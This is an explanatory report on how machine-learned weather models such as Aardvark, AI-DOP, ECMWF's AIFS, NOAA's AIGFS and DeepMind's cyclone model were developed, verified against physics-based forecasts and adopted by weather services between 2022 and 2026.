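Conventional assimilation starts from the previous forecast, which carries forward information from earlier observations, but Aardvark's encoder uses only readings from the preceding 24 hours. The group chose this simpler design because networks that carry information forward are hard to train.

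Aardvark relied on ERA5, a physics-based product, during training, but it uses no such product when it makes a forecast. The group first trained the encoder to reproduce ERA5 from raw observations, and the processor to predict one ERA5 state from another. They then fine-tuned the processor on the encoder's imperfect output and trained the decoder on real station readings. Finally, they tuned all three together for a chosen variable and region.

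In tests on 2018, Aardvark matched or beat the American GFS at most lead times on seven of eight headline variables, all except Z500. It came close to HRES on most variables, with larger errors high in the atmosphere and at short lead times. It used about 8 per cent of the observations available to conventional systems. Aardvark did much worse on every variable when the group retrained its encoder without satellite data. These results are impressive for a first system, but the coarse grid hides much of the detail that HRES provides, and GFS is easier to beat than HRES.

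Allen and colleagues quoted the 2021 Jülich review's sentence about "fundamental breakthroughs", as Huawei's researchers had in 2022, and replied that the breakthroughs were "happening earlier than expected". Unlike Huawei's reply, theirs concerned the goal the review had in mind, which covered the whole chain from observations to forecast.

### ECMWF's direct observation prediction

ECMWF's AI-DOP (direct observation prediction) project also trains without reanalysis. *An update on AI–DOP* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, winter 2024–25) reported the first skilful medium-range forecasts made purely from observations.

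*AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, describes how the project's model, GraphDOP, worked a year later. An encoder summarises 12 hours of observations as 1,024 numbers at each point of a grid about 100 km apart. A processor advances this summary in three-hour steps, and a decoder converts it into predicted observations, such as the temperature at a station or the radiation a satellite should record. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the real readings. Nobody specifies what the summary should contain. According to ECMWF slides, the network has to learn a representation of the atmosphere to predict what the instruments will measure next.

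Boucher and colleagues compared GraphDOP with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022, using observations as the reference. In the upper air outside the tropics, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was more accurate, especially on Z500. Near the ground, GraphDOP was more accurate for temperature until day four and for wind through day ten. Its temperature error began at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the IFS.

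The results near the ground somewhat overstate GraphDOP's skill relative to the IFS, because GraphDOP had learned from station readings to correct for local conditions, while the IFS output was uncorrected. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, possibly because its training data lacked snow observations.

By November 2026 AI-DOP was running in real time as a prototype. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), two versions run every day, on grids of about 100 km and about 30 km. The model processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and starts its forecast within minutes of the newest data arriving. It has to handle late, missing and faulty readings, which the researchers could clean up in experiments on past weather. It uses only some of the available instruments. ECMWF sees no basic obstacle to hourly or even half-hourly forecasts, but it has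 not put the system into official service.

Other developers have kept part of the conventional forecasting process. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's newest operational model, which still starts from ECMWF analyses but adds hourly satellite images. The latest analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old, but the images are about an hour old, so the model can issue a new forecast every hour.

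### Why the forecast model fell first

The Jülich group thought the whole forecasting chain was a better target for deep learning than the forecast model alone. The table shows what training data developers had for each part of the chain and when a learned version matched the conventional one.

| Part of the chain | Input for training | Target for training | Learned version caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
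| Post-processing | Past forecasts | Station readings | In use by 2021 |
| Single forecast | Complete ERA5 maps | Complete ERA5 maps | 2022 |
| Ensemble forecast | Complete ERA5 maps | Complete ERA5 maps | 2023 |
| Whole chain, with help from reanalysis | Raw observations | ERA5 maps, then station readings | Ahead of GFS on many scores in 2025, behind HRES |
| Whole chain, from observations alone | Raw observations | Raw observations | Only near the ground, and for about a day aloft |

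Developers of forecast models only had to pair each complete ERA5 map with a later one, because assimilation had already filled the gaps and removed many of the instruments' errors.

Raw observations come with none of this. A polar-orbiting satellite measures one strip of the globe now and a different strip six hours later, so the data rarely show how the same patch of air changed. Many instruments have short records, and each new one measures something slightly different. Both the inputs and the targets contain errors. Allen and colleagues describe the forecast step as among the easiest parts to replace and assimilation as the most challenging.

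Developers' choices fit this explanation. Aardvark's developers used ERA5 to get around the short records. The Chinese system *FuXiWeather2* (2026) was trained on both raw observations and reanalysis, partly to keep its output physically consistent. ObsCast, described in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), uses no physics-based data at any stage. However, it covers only selected regions, and the paper recommends the approach to organisations with enough local data.

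Training on reanalysis may eventually hold learned models back. Boucher and colleagues argue that a network trained only on ERA5 inherits the limits of the assimilation system, which leaves some of the information in satellite data unused.

In 2021, the availability of training data would have been a better guide to the order in which neural networks would take over the steps of forecasting than how neatly a network might replace the whole system. The forecast model already had a large, clean set of inputs matched with correct answers in ERA5, which had been public since 2019.

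It is harder to predict when learned systems will overtake the whole chain from observations to forecast. Learned models overtook the conventional forecast model about four years after Dueben and Bauer's 2018 experiment. If the whole chain takes as long, counting from ECMWF's first skilful forecasts from observations in the winter of 2024–25, learned systems would overtake it around the end of 2028, but this extrapolates from a single case. Researchers now have far more staff and computing than in 2018, which could make progress faster, but they cannot recover measurements that past satellites never took. Models like WeatherNext 3 may also replace assimilation one data source at a time, in which case there may be no clear date when it was overtaken.

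## How ECMWF put a machine-learned model into service

ECMWF took its machine-learned forecast model, AIFS, from a first experimental version to round-the-clock operation in 16 months. When the model entered official service, researchers were still arguing about record extremes, and ECMWF's data assimilation still depended on physics.

### From borrowed models to AIFS

In early 2023, when ECMWF began running Pangu-Weather and other outside models, three people coordinated its machine-learning work, and only one of them, Matthew Chantry, was an active machine-learning scientist. An ECMWF article from that time, reposted by Meteorological Technology International, describes a workshop where some participants thought learned methods would eventually replace numerical weather prediction, though most expected the two to coexist. Chantry thought that if progress continued at the same pace, learned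 methods might do a large share of ECMWF's forecasting within a decade. ECMWF put a learned model into official service about two years later.

ECMWF prepared by running the outside models, which took few resources. It wrote a software package that could run several of them from one interface and released the code so that meteorologists elsewhere could repeat its tests. According to ECMWF, experienced forecasters followed live cases on the public charts and generally found the results favourable. That summer ECMWF's Council, which represents the member states, backed the four-year machine-learning project, whose main targets included an operational ensemble within two years.

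The first AIFS appeared on 13 October 2023. A team of twelve had built it in a few months, using a graph network like those in Keisler's model and GraphCast. The model had a one-degree grid and did not forecast rain. ECMWF (2023) published a chart of its Z500 errors for one summer and called the results "very promising", but warned that Z500 error was only one measure. The IFS still offered far more variables and a much finer grid.

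| Date | Step | Result that ECMWF reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First experimental AIFS | Promising Z500 errors |
| January 2024 | Quarter-degree grid, more variables | Better scores than the first version, especially near the ground |
| June 2024 | First experimental ensemble | – |
| February 2025 | AIFS Single in official service | Up to 20% better than physics-based models |
| July 2025 | AIFS ENS in official service | Up to 20% better than physics-based models |
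| August 2025 | AIFS Single 1.1 | Correction of a rainfall fault |
| May 2026 | Version 2 of both systems | Wave-height errors about 10% lower than the IFS's |
| December 2026 | Experimental forecasts for six weeks | As skilful as the IFS ensemble from week 2 to week 6 |

The January 2024 version combined graph networks with transformers, according to ECMWF's *European met services pool resources to intensify use of AI* (2024). ECMWF had aimed for an ensemble from the start, and Lang and Chantry's *Enter the ensembles* (2024) described the single-forecast version as a stepping stone towards it.

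### From a good score to official service

A model trained only on ERA5 is fitted to analyses made with the 2016 version of the IFS, but in daily use it starts from the analysis of whichever version is running. ECMWF therefore trained AIFS further on its operational analyses. The pre-operational version used two years of them. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that used seven years and improved scores by around 4 to 6 per cent. The paper attributes most of the improvement, apart from the gains in rainfall, to the additional data and the more recent analyses.

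Rain took more work. The pre-operational AIFS often predicted negative rainfall and too much drizzle. It also forecast more rain from convection (showers and thunderstorms) than rain in total, which is impossible. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer to the network that rules out such values. If x is the network's raw output for total rain and c its raw output for the convective share, the forecasts become

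$$\text{total} = \max(0,\,x), \qquad \text{convective} = \min\big(1,\max(0,\,c)\big)\times \text{total}$$

The layer changes a raw total of −0.4 mm to zero. If the raw total is 5 mm and the raw share is 1.3, the layer cuts the share to 1, so the convective rain is 5 mm. Because the limits also apply during training, the network can use any negative number to mean "no rain" and no longer has to output exactly zero. When the group retrained the model without the limit on total rain, its rainfall scores for summer 2023 fell to about those of the old version. This simple physical rule clearly helped, although the Jülich review had overestimated how much learned models would need such rules built in.

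The developers added other variables because users wanted them. Energy companies use forecasts of solar radiation and of wind 100 metres above the ground to estimate output from solar panels and turbines. The developers added snowfall, cloud cover, runoff and soil moisture at the same time.

Official service also required reliable delivery. Staff at ECMWF support operational systems at all hours, and national weather services build their own forecasts and warnings on the output. ECMWF reported that AIFS Single sent 130 gigabytes of data to 46 sites on its first full day.

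By then, users had been able to try AIFS for 16 months. It had run four times a day since October 2023, and its forecasts were open to the public. Individual cases helped to build trust. In January 2025, a snowstorm expected about once a century hit the US Gulf Coast. AIFS indicated it ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS did, though its training data contained no clear parallel. Moldovan and colleagues selected this case, so it shows that AIFS can forecast an unfamiliar event but not how often it does.

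The member states gave their approval mainly through budgets and strategy. According to ECMWF's *First update to the AIFS*, they approved two major initiatives to develop and test machine learning across their forecasting systems. In December 2024 the Council adopted a strategy that made an operational AIFS a priority.

Monitoring mattered most after the launch. AIFS Single performed very well at first, then began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff called "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) traced the fault to a new IFS version that had changed the soil moisture in the starting analysis. Rain makes soil wet, but the network had also learned to treat wet soil as a sign of rain. ECMWF corrected the soil data and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture, which also improved the scores slightly. The fault arose from an effort to make the model more useful, since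 soil moisture was one of the variables added for the operational version. Tests on past weather could not have revealed it, because the soil data had not yet changed.

### Where the IFS was still better

When AIFS Single entered service on 25 February 2025, ECMWF (2025) announced that it outperformed physics-based models on many measures, with gains of up to 20 per cent. That figure is a maximum and doesn't show the typical gain. Moldovan and colleagues found that in medium-range forecasts for 2023, AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS, measured by the anomaly correlation of Z500 and of temperature at 850 hPa. At NWP's usual rate of progress, a lead of that size takes five to ten years. Ten years would meet AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, but learned models had built up this lead over more than two years.

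AIFS was about one day ahead of the IFS overall in forecasting daily rainfall. But it predicted falls of more than 10 mm too rarely, and the IFS scored better on them. AIFS also forecast half-cloudy skies too often, when real skies are mostly either clear or overcast. Both faults probably came from training on squared error, which rewards forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes.

The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July, and ECMWF (2025) again reported gains of up to 20 per cent. It called the physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for fine detail, because that ensemble used a 9 km grid and AIFS ENS a 31 km one. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the physics-based ensemble also remained better for wind near the ground and for temperature about 16 km up.

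Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in a day in April 2025. AIFS ENS and the IFS ensemble both showed early that extreme rain was possible, but both forecast too little, and AIFS ENS underestimated it more. AIFS ENS also had too wide a spread for many upper-air variables. It starts from the same set of altered analyses as the IFS ensemble, which include extra disturbances meant to make the IFS ensemble more reliable. Since AIFS ENS makes smaller errors, it may need smaller disturbances.

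Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, the annual review for the member states, found that AIFS usually reduced medium-range errors by 5 to 15 per cent. The physics-based IFS was still better on the intensity of tropical cyclones. It was also improving. An upgrade in November 2024 improved the ensemble's upper-air scores more than any other upgrade since 2011.

### Adoption lags, old and new

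Two earlier innovations at ECMWF, ensemble forecasting and four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), offer a comparison. The American scientist Cecil Leith analysed the use of ensembles in forecasting in 1974. In 1986, François-Xavier Le Dimet and Olivier Talagrand set out the mathematics of 4D-Var, which fits an estimate of the atmosphere to observations over a whole time window.

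| Innovation | Starting point | Official service | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned single forecast | Pangu-Weather paper, November 2022 | February 2025 | 27 months |
| Learned ensemble | GenCast paper, December 2023 | July 2025 | 18 months |
| Physics-based ensemble | Leith, 1974 | 1992 | 18 years |
| 4D-Var | Le Dimet and Talagrand, 1986 | 1997 | 11 years |

The table's comparison favors the learned models because it dates them from a later stage of development. Leith and the French pair had ideas that nobody could yet run at full scale, while Pangu-Weather and GenCast were finished models with winning scores. For learned single forecasts, a fairer starting point is Dueben and Bauer's 2018 experiment, which gives a lag of six to seven years, still shorter than either precedent. The starting dates for the older methods are also debatable, since Edward Epstein had proposed a related way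 of forecasting probabilities in 1969.

The difference is partly due to computing power. An ensemble multiplies the computing a forecast needs by the number of members, and 4D-Var has to run versions of the model forwards and backwards many times, so both had to wait for faster computers. AIFS took about three days to train and then needed almost no computing to run. ECMWF could also add AIFS without removing anything, so users who distrusted it could go on using the IFS, whereas a faulty 4D-Var analysis would have damaged every forecast that started from it.

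AIFS Single took 27 months. ECMWF had a first experimental version after about 11 months and spent the other 16 running and improving it. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual time from research to operations at around a year, so the second stage was not unusually quick. The final stage was faster for AIFS ENS, which entered service less than seven months after ECMWF published the model's training method in December 2024.

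The two older lags, applied to the 2018 experiment, would have implied official service between 2029 and 2036. ECMWF's short-term plans were much more accurate. In spring 2025 Pinnington and colleagues wrote that ECMWF aimed to put the ensemble into service that summer, and it did.

### The upgrade that made learned forecasts worse

In May 2026 ECMWF introduced a new version of the IFS, Cycle 50r1, with closer links between the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice. Beforehand, staff started each learned model from both the old and new analyses for two months of the previous winter. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that the IFS improved, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet stayed about the same, and GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS got worse.

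The three that got worse had all received extra training on operational analyses, which had made them more accurate but also more dependent on the exact character of those analyses. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that, in tests, the new analysis raised the first AIFS version's errors for temperature near the ground by up to 20 per cent.

ECMWF had only five months of trial data from the new IFS to retrain AIFS on. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that when they finished the training on the trial data alone, the network either learned too little about the new analysis or overfitted. Mixing the trial data with older analyses worked better. The main remaining weakness was temperature over Arctic sea ice, where errors measured against the analysis rose by as much as 30 per cent. AIFS ENS still generally beat the IFS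 there when measured against observations.

AIFS Single version 2 also produces less blurred maps, but its RMSE and anomaly correlation are slightly worse. Chantry and colleagues still considered the forecast more useful. ECMWF was now willing to accept slightly worse results on the kind of score where learned models had first overtaken the IFS.

Version 2 went live together with the new IFS on 12 May. ECMWF (2026) highlighted its first learned forecasts of waves and snow cover, both better than those of the IFS. Users had been testing data from the new systems since February, which ECMWF required all of them to do. On 12 May ECMWF also stopped running the outside models, including Pangu-Weather, which it had run for about three years. The outside models were ageing, two of them did not forecast rain, and several national services now offered learned forecasts of their own.

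Work on less familiar problems fell behind schedule. ECMWF's slides (2026) set a target of the second quarter of 2026 for an experimental sub-seasonal model, which looks up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF announced it on 4 December. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the model takes steps of 24 hours, so a six-week forecast needs 42 steps instead of the 168 that AIFS ENS would need. This gives errors fewer chances to build up. The developers kept five years of data, 2007 to 2011, out of training to use for testing, because the slow tropical and stratospheric patterns that make such forecasts possible occur only a few times a year.

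The new model matches the IFS ensemble's probabilistic skill from week 2 to week 6 and has much smaller systematic errors. Its forecasts of tropical convection linked to the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of cloud and rain that travels around the tropics, also stay useful about eight days further ahead than those of the IFS. Matching the IFS overall is a more modest result than AIFS achieved in the medium range, and the system is still experimental.

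### Two strategies and a change in working methods

ECMWF's strategy for 2021–2030 centred its science on physical models and used machine learning to assist them. The strategy for 2025–2034 keeps that assistance and adds learned models that produce complete forecasts. According to ECMWF's summary, the centre would put AIFS into service as both a single forecast and an ensemble, study learned models of other parts of the Earth system, research forecasting directly from observations, and produce training data for its member states. Work on physical models continues, including global simulations on grids of around a kilometre. The vision for 2035 is of data-driven methods "anchored on physics-based modelling".

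The Council approved the new plan 14 months after the first AIFS went online and about ten weeks before AIFS Single entered service, so the plan recorded a change that was already under way. Rewriting the plan every five years did more to keep ECMWF's plans realistic than any forecast in the 2021 document.

Writing in a personal capacity in 2026, Dueben and Bauer, who ran the 2018 experiment, and three colleagues argued that weather centres must change how they work. Scientists have traditionally made small improvements to very large programs. The group wants centres to divide these programs into modules with clear interfaces and automatic tests, so that AI agents can write and check code and move it between types of computer. Staff would then spend more time designing tests and supervising. Centres would also supply trusted datasets and benchmarks to people who build models elsewhere.

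They warn that when the same scores guide both training and evaluation, a model can do well on every test and still perform badly on whatever developers didn't test. If agents do most of the work, staff may also lose the knowledge needed to explain a failure. The group therefore recommends keeping scientists involved in daily operations and deliberately testing how systems fail. They call their account a plausible scenario and "not a forecast of an inevitable path". This caution makes the new paper harder to score than Dueben's 2020 answer of "Unlikely…".

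### How long the IFS will be needed

AIFS still starts every forecast from an IFS analysis, and ECMWF needs new analyses to retrain it, as the 2026 upgrade showed. The IFS also provides a check in situations without precedent. ECMWF asks, for example, how a learned model would represent the effects of a volcanic eruption. In September 2026, ECMWF (2026) was still defending its investment in supercomputers, partly because physics-based forecasts and data assimilation must run on a strict schedule with spare capacity for urgent reruns.

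ECMWF considers it unlikely that physical models will leave its service "in the foreseeable future". Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) at the UK Met Office warn in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* that a system fed only by observations could be vulnerable when an instrument fails or its calibration changes. Even if such systems prove reliable, the researchers expect weather services to introduce them alongside existing ones. They also think the best forecasts may combine the two methods, for example by using a learned forecast of large-scale winds and temperatures to steer a detailed physical model. The Met Office has a large investment in physical models, but "rain pox" supports its worry about changing inputs.

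That episode also weakens the case for keeping the IFS, because an IFS upgrade caused the trouble. Dueben and colleagues point out that relying on traditional systems ties learned models to those systems' slow development, and report that gains in global scores are beginning to slow. They also doubt that new supercomputers will give physical models more useful computing per euro. If a learned system could work from observations alone, ECMWF would have less reason to pay for frequent IFS upgrades.

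Dueben and colleagues see the main question as whether observations alone contain enough information for competitive forecasts. ECMWF's own prototype has not yet matched the IFS overall. If the approach succeeded, forecasts would no longer need a physics-based analysis as a starting point. The network would be less able to replace the IFS as a check, because unprecedented events would be missing from its training data too.

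"Foreseeable future" is as hard to score as "unlikely" was in 2020. A prediction would be easier to score if it gave the year in which ECMWF will first issue an official forecast without a physics-based analysis, or stop upgrading the IFS. In 2026 ECMWF was still planning another major version of the IFS after its next supercomputer enters service.

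## How the United States and other national services followed

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put its first machine-learned global models into official service on 17 December 2025, almost ten months after ECMWF. NOAA adapted GraphCast, whose trained weights DeepMind had released publicly, whereas ECMWF had built its own model.

### NOAA's three systems

American researchers had tried learned models on live storms since 2023, and in 2024 NOAA was running GraphCast experimentally from its own analyses. GraphCast had learned from ECMWF's data, so NOAA trained it further on recent American analyses. The resulting weights, NOAA explains, draw on ERA5, ECMWF's operational data and NOAA's own. The work belonged to Project EAGLE, short for Experimental AI Global and Limited-area Ensemble, and led to three systems:

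- AIGFS makes a single forecast and is the learned counterpart of the physics-based GFS. It uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).
- AIGEFS is an ensemble. Unofficial Networks (2025) puts its computing at 9 per cent of what the physics-based ensemble, GEFS, needs. Its forecasts stay useful 18 to 24 hours longer.
- HGEFS pools the members of AIGEFS and GEFS. In early tests it consistently beat both, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

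GraphCast gives one forecast, and DeepMind had found that an ensemble made only by altering its starting state was overconfident. NOAA varied the network as well as the starting state, using weights saved at several points during the extra training to form a 31-member ensemble.

The success of HGEFS may seem odd, since it dilutes the better ensemble with the worse one. Suppose a learned forecast has a typical error a, a physics-based one has a typical error b, neither has a systematic bias, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The average of the two forecasts then has an error of

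$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2\rho ab}$$

If a is 1.0, b is 1.1 and ρ is 0.6, the result is 0.94, so mixing in the worse forecast reduces the error by 6 per cent. If ρ is 0.9, the result is 1.02, so mixing increases the error by 2 per cent. NOAA's finding therefore suggests that its two kinds of model still made fairly different mistakes, although HGEFS also benefits from having more members.

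AIGFS predicts cyclone tracks more accurately than the GFS at longer lead times. NOAA acknowledged at the launch that the first version predicted cyclone intensity less accurately.

### The National Hurricane Center's trial

NOAA's National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the path and peak wind of every tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. In June 2025 it began testing a cyclone model from Google DeepMind. According to MeriTalk, Google supplied forecasts in near real time and displayed them on a website, while NOAA evaluated them and agreed to publish the results. Google's engineers had developed the model with scientists from NHC and Colorado State University (Michigan Public, 2025).

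That June, WJXT's *National Hurricane Center teams up with Google AI to improve hurricane forecasts* (2025) reported that NHC was not using the model for official forecasts. This changed within the season as forecasters gained experience and began to consult the learned models alongside their other guidance, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

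NHC already had a procedure for comparing a new model with the old ones. Forecasters publish three hours after the nominal start of each six-hour cycle, but a GFS run takes about four hours to arrive. NHC's software therefore shifts the previous run so that the storm's position and strength match the latest observations. After the season, NHC scores the forecasts against its best reconstruction of the storm's history, using only the cycles for which all the models are available.

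The 2025 results come from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. This table gives average track error in kilometres, converted from nautical miles.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (ensemble average) | 49 | 123 | 321 | 84 | 162 |
| NHC official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 | 97 | 207 |
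| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 | 190 | 323 | 131 | 252 |
| GFS | 85 | 238 | 671 | 145 | 295 |
| GEFS (ensemble average) | 74 | 186 | 356 | 143 | 306 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" NHC at short lead times in the Atlantic, which is modest wording for an error 18 per cent lower at three days. DeepMind's average track error was lower than NHC's through day four in the Atlantic and from 36 hours onward in the eastern Pacific. These track results contradict Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpassed any individual model.

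Some of the comparisons make DeepMind's model look better than it is. The GFS is a weak baseline, and Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that the GFS's five-day track error that year was the highest in 20 years. An ensemble average also usually has a lower error than a single run, so GEFS, an ensemble, is a fairer baseline. Against GEFS, DeepMind's advantage in the Atlantic was 34 per cent at three days and 10 per cent at five. The five-day samples are small, and consecutive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. The comparison with NHC may understate the model's relative skill, however, because NHC forecasters had seen its output before they issued their own forecasts.

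### Intensity

Cyclone intensity had been a weakness of learned models since Pangu-Weather. NHC measures skill as the percentage improvement on a simple statistical baseline that knows only the storm's recent behaviour and what past storms did:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Here e_b is the baseline's error and e_f is the forecast's error. The next table gives the average error in peak wind speed, in km/h. HAFS-A is one of NOAA's physics-based hurricane models, which simulate a limited region in fine detail.

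| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (ensemble average) | 17 | 27 | 41 | 24 | 31 |
| NHC official forecast | 17 | 27 | 38 | 19 | 26 |
| HAFS-A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 26 | 22 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 27 | 55 | 65 | 38 | 48 |
| Statistical baseline | 25 | 57 | 69 | 36 | 45 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day forecasts had a skill of about 53 per cent, the same as NHC's, while ECMWF's physics-based forecast had a skill of about 5 per cent. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind trailed NHC at every lead time, and HAFS-A was the best at four and five days.

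So not all learned models had this weakness. DeepMind had trained its model on about 45 years of cyclone records as well as global weather data, while ECMWF's learned model had no such specialised training. In 2025 ECMWF's model had lower track errors than the official forecast but practically no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The contrast suggests that much of the problem came from the training data, because global analyses show cyclones as too weak. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut its single forecast's intensity error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season.

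Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, shows how forecasters used the models in an official forecast. Four days before landfall, NHC predicted a path that was about 20 km off. It also forecast a Category 5 landfall almost three days ahead, when the storm was a Category 1. DeepMind's model matched or slightly beat NHC on track, but NHC beat every model on intensity at nearly every lead time. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, say better regional models and the new AI ensembles gave forecasters the confidence to predict faster strengthening. Comparing the accuracy of people and models cannot measure this benefit.

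### The 2026 season

The second season had fewer Atlantic storms to learn from. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, compared with averages of 14 and seven. The available scores are preliminary and combine the Atlantic with the busier Pacific. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's track errors up to 6 September were as much as 30 per cent lower than NHC's at five days, and its intensity errors were about the same. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a weighted blend of models that corrects for each one's recent biases.

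Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in early September, showed that a forecast can have a low average error and still be unsteady. DeepMind had by far the lowest track error, but its early forecasts swung back and forth between runs, while NHC moved its track gradually eastward. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the scores, judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials cannot start and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

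A month later, NHC's caution made its track forecast for Isaias less accurate. On 7 October it shifted the track east, but the new track still lay west of DeepMind's, as EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reported. Two days later the storm struck near Destin, Florida. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes scores from the company HurriLab in which DeepMind's ensembles came first, the learned ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA next, and both physics-based ensembles well behind. The physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late, while DeepMind predicted its time to within a few hours three days ahead. Hogsett, who founded HurriLab after leading the introduction of AI models at NHC, is not a neutral judge, but the landfall is easy to check. NHC's intensity forecast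 again beat DeepMind's.

Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told Meszaros (2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*) that AI was bringing a decade's worth of improvement in a year. The gain is smaller when measured against NHC's record. NHC's three-day Atlantic track errors fell by about 75 per cent in two decades, or nearly 7 per cent a year, so DeepMind's 18 per cent lead in 2025 equals about three years of progress. Five-day errors fell by 60 to 70 per cent, so the 30 per cent lead in 2026 equals about seven years.

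### Other national services

The UK Met Office developed its model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph network that borrows heavily from GraphCast. The finer of FastNet's two versions has the same number of mesh points and rounds of message passing as GraphCast. On data from 2022, both versions beat the Met Office's physics-based global model on a range of scores. The version with a one-degree grid did best overall, though the researchers scored both on a coarser grid, so fine detail did not count. In September 2025 the Met Office was still working towards operational use.

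Germany's weather service, the DWD, built AICON, a machine-learned counterpart to its physics-based model ICON. The DWD used Anemoi, software that ECMWF and several national services developed together, and trained AICON on a reanalysis made with ICON. A service that trains on its own reanalysis depends less on ERA5, but it first needs a good one.

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) introduced Fengqing, a global medium-range model, in June 2024, along with separate learned systems for forecasting the next few hours and several weeks ahead. Chinese companies and universities had already built strong models, including Pangu-Weather and FuXi, so CMA could draw on local expertise.

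In the summer of 2025, the agriculture ministry in India, a lower-middle-income country, sent about 38 million farmers machine-learned forecasts of the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined Google's hybrid model NeuralGCM, ECMWF's AIFS and historical rainfall data. Farmers mainly needed one date, to decide when to sow, so the ministry did not need a complete forecasting system.

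Models that run without a supercomputer could help poorer services most, since few of them can afford one. But a model that is accurate on average worldwide may be less accurate in a particular region. Rowell and Kupssinskü (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil*, compared the operational version of GraphCast with HRES in four regions. In the southern winter, when weather systems move through quickly, GraphCast was worse than HRES on Z500 over southern Brazil from day two to day seven and better after that. They note that regional tests like this are still scarce in the Global South. A service without the staff to run them has to either adopt a model without testing it locally or wait.

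### Adoption lags on one clock

The table gives each lag in months from the Pangu-Weather paper of November 2022. A trial means a service runs or evaluates a model without relying on it. Guidance means forecasters consult the model for real forecasts, and official service means the agency guarantees round-the-clock delivery. A dash marks a stage with no firm date.

| Service and model | Trial | Guidance for forecasters | Official service |
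|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, AIFS | October 2023 (11) | – | February 2025 (27) |
| CMA, Fengqing | June 2024 (19) | – | – |
| NOAA, AIGFS and AIGEFS | 2024 (14–25) | 2025 hurricane season (31–36) | December 2025 (37) |
| NHC, DeepMind's cyclone model | June 2025 (31) | 2025 hurricane season (31–36) | None: people issue the official forecast |
| Met Office, FastNet | By September 2025 (34) | – | Not by September 2025 (over 34) |

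India's messages to farmers went out after about 31 months, but they were a seasonal programme and fit none of the columns. The NHC row makes adoption look slower than it was, because DeepMind's cyclone model became public only in June 2025 and forecasters were using it within months. The completed lags are also biased toward short ones, because they come from two of the best-equipped agencies in the world. Services that have yet to adopt anything will add longer lags.

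### What set the pace

Free access to GraphCast's weights, ERA5 and the papers describing the networks mattered most at the start, because it let NOAA fine-tune a finished model and the Met Office copy a proven design. This reduced the need for in-house machine-learning skills but did not remove it. The Met Office relied on a research institute, and NHC relied on Google.

Late delivery was another obstacle. Many of the AI systems NHC tried in 2025 were still under development, and some were not consistently available on time. NHC's software can adjust an older run to the current storm, but only if that run is no more than 12 hours old.

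Missing variables hindered the move from trial to service. FastNet's first version predicts 72 values at each grid point, including temperature, wind, humidity and pressure, but not rain, so the Met Office could hardly use it to replace its main British forecast. AIGFS had a similar gap in cyclone intensity, but NOAA launched it anyway because forecasters could get intensity from other models.

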